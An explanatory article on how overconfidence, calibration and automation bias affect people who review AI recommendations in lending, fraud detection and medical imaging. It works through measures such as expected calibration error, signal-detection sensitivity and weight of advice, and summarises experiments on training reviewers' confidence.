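# Overconfidence and Vigilance in Human Supervision of AI Decisions

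## What is overconfidence in the supervision of AI, and how is it measured?

Banks, payment firms and public agencies often let an AI system recommend a decision and ask a person, the reviewer, to check it before it takes effect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it, to make harm rarer and less severe. Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants, and it can damage both monitoring and intervention. A reviewer who is too sure of the AI sees little reason to look for errors, while one who is too sure of their own judgement changes recommendations that were right.

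### From score to outcome

Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a loan of €40,000. A statistical model of past loans uses the bakery's accounts and payment history to estimate a 12% chance of default. The bank lends only when the risk is below 8%, so the system recommends a refusal. A loan officer can accept the refusal, override it and lend, or escalate the file to a senior colleague. This officer knows that roadworks closed the bakery's street for three months, which explains the bad quarter behind the score. Lenders call such facts soft information, because they are not in the model's data. The bank will learn over the next few years whether the bakery repays, but only if it makes the loan.

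Now suppose a customer of the same bank sends €2,300 late at night to an account they have never paid before. A fraud model gives the payment a risk score of 0.91 out of 1. The bank's threshold is 0.80, so the system holds the payment and sends an alert to an analyst's queue. The analyst can confirm the alert and block the payment, override it and release the money, or escalate to a specialist team. The bank usually finds out whether the payment was fraudulent sooner than it learns the outcome of a loan, because customers report losses from fraud and complain when legitimate payments are blocked.

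Barot (2024) describes both arrangements in a survey of oversight designs, *Believing or doubting*, written for the innovation laboratory of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. In the first, the system makes a suggestion on every case and an employee applies or rejects it. In the second, the system raises an alert only when it detects a risk, and an employee decides whether to validate the alert. The second saves a lot of labour but, as Barot points out, it depends on the system catching every dangerous case. A fraudulent payment with a score of 0.60 goes through without anyone looking at it, however careful the analyst is.

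Nearly every measure of overconfidence or reliance assumes that someone can eventually tell which recommendations were right, and in lending that is often hard. If the 12% figure is accurate, 88 of every 100 applicants like the bakery would repay. Most refusals of such applicants would therefore turn away someone who would have repaid, yet refusing them all may be sound business at the interest rate the bank charges. This is why a single repaid loan is weak evidence that an officer was right to override a refusal. The default rate across many overrides is stronger evidence. If fewer than 8% of the loans that officers rescued from refusal go on to default, the officers were improving on the recommendations. Fraud is easier to score case by case, because a payment either was fraudulent or wasn't.

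### Three forms of overconfidence and two objects

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one's own performance was better than it was, as when a student believes they got five answers right on a ten-item quiz but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student thinks their score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Of the empirical studies Moore and Healy found, about 64% examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

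It is tempting to treat the three as one trait, but the first two often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores and also believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks they underestimate their scores and believe that they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without any appeal to vanity. Someone who has just finished a task has a prior expectation of the score, $m$, and a rough impression of how it went, $y$. A sensible estimate lies between the two:

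$$\text{estimated score} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,y, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

People know even less about how others did, so their estimates of others stay closer to the prior. Suppose a loan officer expects to be right on 80 files in 100, and the weight $\alpha$ on that prior is 0.4 for the officer's own score and 0.7 for colleagues' scores (the weights are invented). If the files are easy and everyone is right on 95, the officer will guess 89 for themselves and 84.5 for the others. If the files are hard and everyone is right on 60, the guesses become 68 and 74. The officer therefore underrates their own accuracy on easy files while ranking themselves above colleagues, and overrates it on hard files while ranking themselves below. A bank that asks officers whether they are better than their colleagues, in order to find out whether they overrate their own accuracy, may reach the wrong conclusion.

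People supervising an AI can be overconfident in the AI or in themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how people who rely too heavily on automated output miss its errors, while people who are too confident in their own abilities override accurate output. Behaviour alone does not show which belief is wrong, because an officer who accepts a model's mistaken refusal may be too sure of the model or too unsure of themselves. Telling these apart requires asking the officer to estimate, for the same case, the probability that they are right and the probability that the model is right.

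### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. A well-calibrated reviewer is correct on 80% of the decisions they are 80% sure about. Likewise, the model's 12% scores are calibrated if about 12% of the loans that receive them default.

The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, apply to people's confidence in their own predictions. (They go on to build a framework that sorts single decisions by whether confidence and correctness match.) The calculation puts $N$ decisions into $M$ groups, or bins, by stated confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the share of decisions that were right, $acc(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $conf(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

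$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Say a reviewer makes 100 decisions. They are 90% confident in 60 of them, and 75% of those are right. They are 60% confident in the other 40, and 60% of those are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so

$$ECE = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09.$$

The whole gap is overconfidence, because the reviewer's confidence differs from their accuracy only where it is higher. The reviewer expected six errors among the 60 confident decisions and made fifteen.

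The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident reviewer could have the same ECE. The difference between average confidence and overall accuracy shows the direction, so it is worth reporting too (here 78% minus 69%, which is also 0.09). But that difference can be misleading on its own, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel out underconfidence in the other. If 80% of the less confident decisions had been right instead of 60%, average confidence would still have been 78% and accuracy would have been 77%. The difference would have been only 0.01, but the ECE would have been 0.17.

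Moore and Healy show that asking for confidence one decision at a time mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure they got an item right is both overrating their performance and too certain of their knowledge, and better arithmetic can't separate the two. Roughly 74% of the studies on overestimation asked for confidence item by item. Part of the remedy is to also ask about a whole batch, for instance how many of the last 100 files the reviewer thinks they got right.

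### Knowing which decisions are wrong

A reviewer can be calibrated on average without knowing which of their judgements are wrong. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* illustrates average calibration with a person who believes they got 75% of the items right, and did. Researchers call the ability to tell right judgements from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which confidence is higher on correct judgements than on incorrect ones.

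One way to measure it is the AUC, or area under the curve, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision was made with higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct decisions from incorrect ones, and 1 means that every correct decision was made with higher confidence than every incorrect one. Machine learning papers usually report a different AUC, which measures how well a model separates two kinds of case, such as defaulters and repayers. The three invented reviewers below are each right on 69 decisions in 100, and the first is the one from the worked example.

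| Reviewer's stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on 60 decisions (45 right), 60% on 40 (24 right) | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 69% on every decision | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% on every decision that was right, 85% on every one that was wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The second reviewer is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help a manager decide which files to recheck. The third is badly overconfident overall, but a manager could find all 31 errors by rechecking every decision made with 85% confidence. Calibration is also easier to fix than sensitivity. Li and Steyvers note that recalibrating an AI system after the fact can often correct its calibration, whereas improving its sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation. Li and Steyvers varied the AI's sensitivity,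 but not the people's, and found that people made better decisions when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn against using a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy as a measure, because a person's habits in using the confidence scale distort it.

Supervision needs sensitivity because an override helps only if the AI is wrong in that particular case. With two possible answers, each override of a wrong recommendation gains one correct decision over simply following the AI, and each override of a right one loses one. So when the AI is more accurate than the person, overrides raise accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove this on the assumption that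 nobody departs from an answer on which person and AI agree. They then checked seven clinical studies. In the four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the condition was not met. By their counts, clinicians who kept their own answer against the AI's were right only 39% to 49% of the time. In the study of knee scans, the AI alone was right on 80% of cases, and the clinicians were right on 77% after seeing its advice. All four studies used a simulated AI and none concerned money, but the same arithmetic applies to loans and payments if the two kinds of error do about equal harm.

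### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Over-reliance is accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both are best stated as rates with their own denominators:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right recommendations rejected}}{\text{all right recommendations}}.$$

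How often reviewers agree with the AI is not a measure of over-reliance, though many organisations would find it simpler to track, because it doesn't record whether the AI was right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 50. Another rejects 50 recommendations that were right and accepts all the wrong ones. Both agree with the AI 95% of the time, but over-reliance is 0% for the first reviewer and 100% for the second. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, make the same objection to counting how often people switch to the AI's answer.

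Self-reported trust is no better a measure, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to share their opinions, or distrust it and still have to rely on it, as a fraud analyst with 200 alerts to clear in a morning might. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier findings that higher trust scores do not necessarily accompany better reliance.

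The accuracy of the final decisions matters more than either, but it does not show how they were made. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who accepts every one without reading it is 95% accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only this accuracy, comparing a person working with AI to the person working alone.

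Ten of the 22 experiments use a stricter pair of measures, which take into account the person's answer before they saw the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly defines over-reliance as changing a correct first answer after wrong advice from the AI. A loan officer who accepts the model's mistaken refusal of the bakery, but would have refused it anyway, has over-relied on the model under the simple rates but not under this definition.

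The stricter measures isolate the AI's influence better, but they require a record of the person's judgement before seeing the AI's output. Researchers collected this in 20 of the 22 experiments. A loan officer who sees the AI's score on opening a file has made no such judgement, so a bank's ordinary logs will usually be enough to calculate only the simple rates. In the same review, 20 of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the review is more useful for deciding how to measure reliance than for estimating how much professionals will rely on AI.

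Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare unless their denominators match. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 20%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. That denominator includes the many questions on which the AI was also right and so could not have misled anyone. The 20% and 1.7% figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is little evidence of which group was more gullible.

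### Supervision as a detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection, a framework psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a faint light or a tumour on a scan. The signal is an error by the AI, and the reviewer has to decide from imperfect evidence whether one is present.

| | Reviewer rejects the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
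| --- | --- | --- |
| AI output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| AI output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of AI errors that end as misses, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that end as false alarms. These terms can confuse fraud teams, who often say "false alarm" when the model flags an honest payment. In the table, that flag is an AI error, and an analyst who confirms it commits a miss. The analyst commits a false alarm by releasing a payment that the model rightly stopped, which may well be the more expensive mistake.

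The gain from this vocabulary is that it separates skill from suspicion. Let $H$ be the share of AI errors that the reviewer catches and $FA$ the share of correct outputs that they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the two standard quantities:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right].$$

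The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and is zero when they can't tell them apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before objecting, and is higher for a reviewer who seldom objects.

Go back to the 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors. A cautious reviewer catches 25 of the errors and wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 correct outputs, which gives a $d'$ of 1.75 and a $c$ of 0.88. A more suspicious reviewer with exactly the same $d'$ and a $c$ of zero would catch about 40 errors and wrongly reject about 181 correct outputs. The second reviewer is no better at the task. They have bought 15 more hits with 143 more false alarms, which pays only if a missed error costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm. A manager who counted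 only the errors caught would prefer the second reviewer every time, and would teach the whole team to object to everything. (The criterion also tends to shift when errors are rare.)

The pooled data of Berger and colleagues show a similar pattern. They use the same mathematics but reverse the labels, so a "hit" means following correct advice. In terms of catching AI errors, people who disagreed with the AI rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time, but they also rejected its right answers 66% of the time. These rates give a $d'$ of only about 0.43, so most of people's apparent vigilance was a habit of sticking to their first answer.

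Estimates of $d'$ are unreliable when the AI makes few errors. A reviewer who sees three AI errors in a month and catches all of them has a hit rate of 1, for which $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, so three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4. Even with this correction, missing one of the three errors lowers $d'$ by 0.83, nearly half of the cautious reviewer's score.

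## What happens when reviewers are too sure of themselves?

Reviewers who overrate their own accuracy override an AI more often than they should. In the worst case, the organisation loses everything it gained by using the AI.

### An officer who always overrides

Suppose a model and a loan officer each predict whether applicants will repay. The model is right on 80% of files and the officer on 65%. Their errors are independent, which means that the officer is as likely to be right on the files the model gets wrong as on any others. Out of 1,000 files, the results are:

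| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 520 | 280 |
| Model wrong | 130 | 70 |

Each file has only two possible answers, so when the officer and the model disagree, one of them must be right. They disagree on 410 files, and the model is right on 280 of these, or 68%. An officer who always followed the model would get 800 files right.

This officer knows that the model is 80% accurate, but she believes that she is 85% accurate. She would therefore expect to be right and the model wrong on 170 files in 1,000, and the reverse on 120. So she thinks she has a 59% chance of being right when they disagree, and she overrides the model every time. Her final decisions are the ones she would have made without the model, and only 65% of them are right.

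Her reasoning is sound apart from the 85%. If she puts her own accuracy at $h$ and the model's at $a$, then

$$P(\text{officer right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + (1-h)a},$$

which is above one half exactly when $h > a$. An officer who put herself at 78% would also be badly overconfident, but she would defer to the model and lose nothing by it. (Real reviewers are surer of some files than of others, so their losses build up more gradually than this.)

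A reviewer who is overconfident in her own judgment can come to distrust the AI. The officer expects to disagree with the model on 290 files but disagrees on 410. She could conclude from the difference that she is less accurate than she thought. But if she still believes she is 85% accurate, she has to conclude that the model is about 63% accurate, which is worse than the bank told her.

### Other reasons to reject good advice

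An officer with an accurate view of her own ability might make the same overrides because she dislikes taking advice from a machine. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm aversion as a tendency to resist relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgement. It often appears after the algorithm makes a mistake. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it still did better than people.

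The officer might instead give the model's advice too little weight, which economists call automation neglect. The difference between this and overconfidence is easiest to see in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because evidence from independent sources adds up on that scale. The officer's true accuracy of 65% corresponds to 0.62 and the model's 80% to 1.39, so she should follow the model whenever they disagree. The overconfident officer gives the model its full 1.39 but counts her own opinion as 1.73. An officer with automation neglect counts her own opinion correctly, as 0.62, but multiplies the model's 1.39 by some weight below one. If the weight is under 0.45, she too overrides the model whenever they disagree, and her final decisions are only 65% accurate.

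To tell these officers apart, a bank would need to ask them how many files in a batch they think they got right. It would also need to record their estimates of the probability of default before and after they see the model's advice, and present some of that advice as coming from an experienced colleague.

| | Her estimate of her own accuracy | Weight she gives the model's advice | Same advice, labelled as a colleague's |
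| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence | Too high | About right | She rejects it too |
| Algorithm aversion | Can be accurate | Too low | She accepts it more often |
| Automation neglect | Can be accurate | Too low | Either result is possible |

The term "automation neglect" describes how far people's beliefs move but not why, so aversion may be one cause. Another is that people discount advice from anyone, in which case an officer would undervalue her colleague's advice as well as the AI's. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020) cites research in which people discounted advice too heavily even when shown that it was good, partly because they could see their own reasons but not the adviser's.

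Reviewers may also override an algorithm to protect their reputations, without holding any mistaken beliefs. In the economic model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a worker overrides an algorithm he knows to be more accurate because following it would suggest that he has no skill of his own. The same paper cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. That result fits every explanation above, so we can't infer from it how many of the judges were overconfident.

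### What radiologists did with the AI's predictions

The best-known evidence for automation neglect comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, but in the best-fitting model of belief updating, they gave those predictions too little weight.

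Automation neglect can't explain the whole result. Agarwal and colleagues show that AI assistance would always be beneficial if automation neglect were the only mistake, since someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough should still gain something. They found a further mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions overlap, but the radiologists combined them as if they were independent. A loan officer makes this mistake if she sees a bad quarter in the bakery's accounts and then treats a high risk score that reflects the same quarter as a separate warning. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in theory, that people who treat overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with an AI's help than without it.

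A more recent paper, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), casts doubt on the model behind the estimate of automation neglect. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is here the unknown way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) The study collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people, who judged, before and after an AI gave its opinion, whether the person in a photograph was over 21. Those who were nearly certain changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted them and hardly at all when it agreed, whereas the model that Agarwal and colleagues used predicts that such people will change theirs least.

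A better-fitting rule is that people move part of the way towards the nearest belief consistent with the recommendation, and don't move if their belief is already consistent with it. After the AI recommended "over 21", people who already put the chance above roughly 62% tended not to change their estimate. Someone who started at 10% and moved a third of the way to 62% (a fraction chosen only for illustration) would end up at 27%. That is a large change, but the person would still answer "under 21". Confident people can therefore respond strongly to an AI and still override it. This result is a reason to doubt the size of the radiologists' automation neglect, but it doesn't prove that the neglect isn't real, because the AI in this experiment gave only a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw probabilities.

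The remedy depends on which problem the officer has. If she gives the model the wrong weight, correcting her opinion of herself does little, but a simpler risk score might change that weight.

### Do overconfident people reject good advice?

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites earlier research which found that people's decisions to accept an algorithm's advice depend largely on how confident they are in their own decisions. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) asked whether people who overestimate their ability reject advice they need. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many they had got right, and 101 guessed too high.

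People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who guessed their score correctly. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate guessers. They were no better at resisting bad advice. Their final answers were 45% accurate, while the accurate guessers reached 61%. Always copying the AI would have given 67%.

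The gap probably exaggerates the effect of overconfidence. He and colleagues sorted people by comparing their guessed scores with their final scores on the same six questions used to measure reliance. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, which makes them more likely to count as an overestimator, so some of the association would appear even if confidence had no influence. Bad luck on the six questions also lowers a person's score and makes them more likely to count as an overestimator. Psychologists have long argued over this problem with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) notes that some think it is merely a statistical effect like regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

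Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, avoided this problem by measuring confidence and the benefit of AI on different items. They asked 732 people to judge the age of faces in 160 photographs, and randomly chose who would get an AI's help on half of them. Without help, participants were right about 65% of the time, much like the officer in the example, and 79.5% of them were overconfident. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained another 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average benefit. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

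The errors also went in the direction expected from the example. More confident people lost most on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost most where it was wrong. Even so, 68% of those with AI help would have done better by copying the AI's answer every time. Caplin and colleagues did not change anyone's calibration, so well-calibrated people may also differ in some other way that helps them use advice. Still, this is better evidence than the comparison of self-assessment groups, because a participant's response to the AI could not affect the measure of their confidence.

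Ma and colleagues use a framework that classes confidence in a single decision as high or low. Confidence matches correctness when a person is sure and right, or unsure and wrong. A person who is sure but wrong is overconfident in that decision, and one who is unsure but right is underconfident. The same four categories apply to the AI. The hardest cases are those where the person's confidence and the AI's are both mismatched, such as when an officer is wrongly sure that the bakery will repay, while the model correctly predicts default with low confidence.

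In the first of three experiments, 94 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as their age, education and occupation. They gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases. When participants disagreed with it, they made more final errors if their confidence had not matched whether their first answer was correct. People with a higher expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, also had higher rates of under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). These correlations partly reflect skill, though. A person who is bad at the task but as confident as everyone else will have a larger calibration error, and will also disagree more often with an AI that is right.

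### Attempts to correct self-confidence

If overconfidence causes bad overrides, correcting it should reduce them. He and colleagues tried to correct it with a tutorial of four questions, two of which the AI got wrong. Participants saw the right answers and an explanation of each mistake they had made. Afterward, people who had misjudged their score on the first six questions were off by an average of 1.14 questions, down from 1.67. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, which was not statistically significant, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves.

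He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators too confident, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes. Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern. People who scored higher than they expected had probably been lucky, so their scores would tend to fall on the next six questions. The fairest test compares everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who answered the same four questions without feedback. The tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in that comparison, so there is little reason to think that it helped the overconfident people or harmed the underestimators.

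For their second experiment, Ma and colleagues took away the AI and tried three corrections on 241 people:

- Some participants had to think of the opposite. Before stating their confidence, they named the facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- Others bet up to ten coins on each prediction, from a balance that they could later turn into money.
- A third group first made 20 practice predictions with feedback on their calibration. After each one they learned the answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

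The groups that thought of the opposite, received feedback or placed bets all made more accurate predictions than a control group. Thinking of the opposite and feedback also reduced calibration error, but betting did not. Thinking of the opposite was the most tiring. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups with improved calibration did. An organisation therefore can't find out who needs correcting by asking reviewers whether their confidence is about right.

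The third experiment brought back the AI, and 57 of the 117 participants went through the feedback session first. Their calibration improved, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. Their under-reliance on the AI fell, but their over-reliance did not. They also made more errors than the untrained group when the AI's confidence was misleading, meaning high for a wrong answer or low for a right one.

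This result supports confidence training less than it appears to. The trained participants were already 78% accurate before they saw any advice, compared with 75% for the AI. People who start with more right answers will reject fewer of the AI's right answers, even if they respond to disagreement exactly as before. Accuracy on the cases where person and AI initially disagreed is a better test of how people use advice, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. The feedback session also gave people 20 extra cases with answers, so practice may explain their higher accuracy. A bank might still value that improvement, but its officers would have learned to judge applicants better rather than when to defer to the AI.

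Feedback also has to show people how their confidence compares with their accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which neither learning the right answers nor payment rules that reward honest probabilities improved calibration. In its own experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgements, seeing the right answer after each, then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally took a test without it. They were right about 70% of the time at the start, but nearly half of the probabilities they gave were 10% or less, or 90% or more.

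One group of novices saw only the AI's verdicts, another saw probabilities that matched its high accuracy, and a third saw probabilities that were too cautious for its accuracy. Only the cautious probabilities made people better calibrated afterwards. Their judgments became less extreme, but there was no clear sign that they got better than the other groups at distinguishing the two kinds of cell. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), whom Caplin and colleagues cite among the studies of calibration training, similarly found that feedback reduced bias without improving sensitivity. An officer who becomes less sure of everything will defer more, but she still won't know which of her disagreements with the AI are worth keeping.

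Working with a very confident AI can undo the benefit of training. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback only partly reduced this effect.

Banks would also struggle to supply the feedback. It often takes 100 or more judgements with known outcomes to estimate how miscalibrated one person is, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. A fraud analyst may collect that many fairly quickly, but a loan officer would have to practise on old files of applicants the bank accepted.

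### Experts and experience

Most of these participants were lay people. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) tested whether the link between calibration and the benefit of AI also holds for experts, using the data on the 227 radiologists. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI. That difference is about as large as the average gain, which was 0.5 points (from 90.1% to 90.6%).

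However, the result is fragile and at best a partial replication. It is no longer statistically significant when Martin measures calibration with the expected calibration error, or when he uses only the largest of the three groups of radiologists. When he uses the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy instead of its size, more confident radiologists gain less, as the example would predict, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

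Experience seems to make people rely more on themselves, which helps when the AI is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The wrong advice cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, but from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Confidence may be part of the reason. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who were more confident in themselves said they thought more critically about AI output, while those who were more confident in the AI said they did so less.

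The same self-reliance is a disadvantage when the AI is right. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites research showing that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts in a field. A paper by He and colleagues describes an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task expressed more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. Whether experience helps therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether experienced people can tell when they are wrong themselves. Experience does not guarantee that they can. Ma and colleagues cite research that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy.

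### When the confident reviewer is right

The officer in the example had no information that the model lacked, and she was equally sure of herself on every file. Suppose instead that on 300 of the 1,000 files she knows something important that isn't in the data, such as the roadworks outside the bakery. She is right on 90% of those files and on about 54% of the rest, so her overall accuracy is still 65%. The model is 80% accurate on both groups. If she overrides the model only on those 300 files, she gets 270 right, and the model gets 560 of the other 700 right. Together they reach 83% accuracy, which is better than either does alone.

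A manager who knew only that the officer was less accurate than the model might forbid overrides and lose those three points. Confidence training could have the same effect if it made her equally doubtful about every file. She has good reason to be very sure of herself on the 300 files, but she would be wrong to be as sure about the other 700.

Knowledge that the AI lacks can help reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved radiologists' diagnoses, although the AI's predictions did not. They also found that AI assistance helped radiologists who were uncertain but harmed those who were confident. Confident reviewers can therefore lose accuracy by deferring to an AI as well as by resisting it.

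Soft information doesn't justify every confident override, because a loan officer can feel just as sure when they have only interpreted the same accounts differently from the model. Field data are needed to tell whether officers' overrides beat the model, and a bank can make this easier to judge by asking officers to record any fact they used that the model didn't have. It can then compare default rates for overrides based on such a fact with those for overrides based on the officer's general impression of the file.

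## What happens when reviewers are too sure of the AI?

Reviewers who are too sure of the AI tend to accept its output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. A commission error is adopting wrong output, as when a fraud analyst blocks an honest payment because the model scored it at 0.91. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the analyst lets through a fraudulent payment that scored 0.60.

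Omission errors are harder to prevent because nothing prompts the reviewer to look. Programmers have a similar problem with AI-written code that runs normally but contains a defect. The main experiments on over-reliance mostly measure commission errors, since participants accept or reject an answer from the AI. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how analysts handle alerts than to what happens to payments that never reach the queue.

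### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Suppose the loan officer who knows about the roadworks would have put the bakery's risk of default at 6% if she had judged it alone. That is below the bank's limit of 8%, so she would have made the loan. But she first sees the model's estimate of 12% on the screen, and she adjusts it down only to 9%. This tendency to stay close to the first number seen is called anchoring. Both estimates are now above the limit, so she sees no reason to ring the bakery and ask how much trade it lost. The agreement also makes her more confident than she would have been alone, so she doesn't escalate the file. Warnings, and rules that make reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the model's, are meant to interrupt this sequence.

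Researchers usually measure the pull of advice with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

The officer's weight is (9 − 6)/(12 − 6) = 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

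In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their estimates overall. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and had more influence under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave a correct estimate alone but a wrong one after seeing inaccurate AI advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

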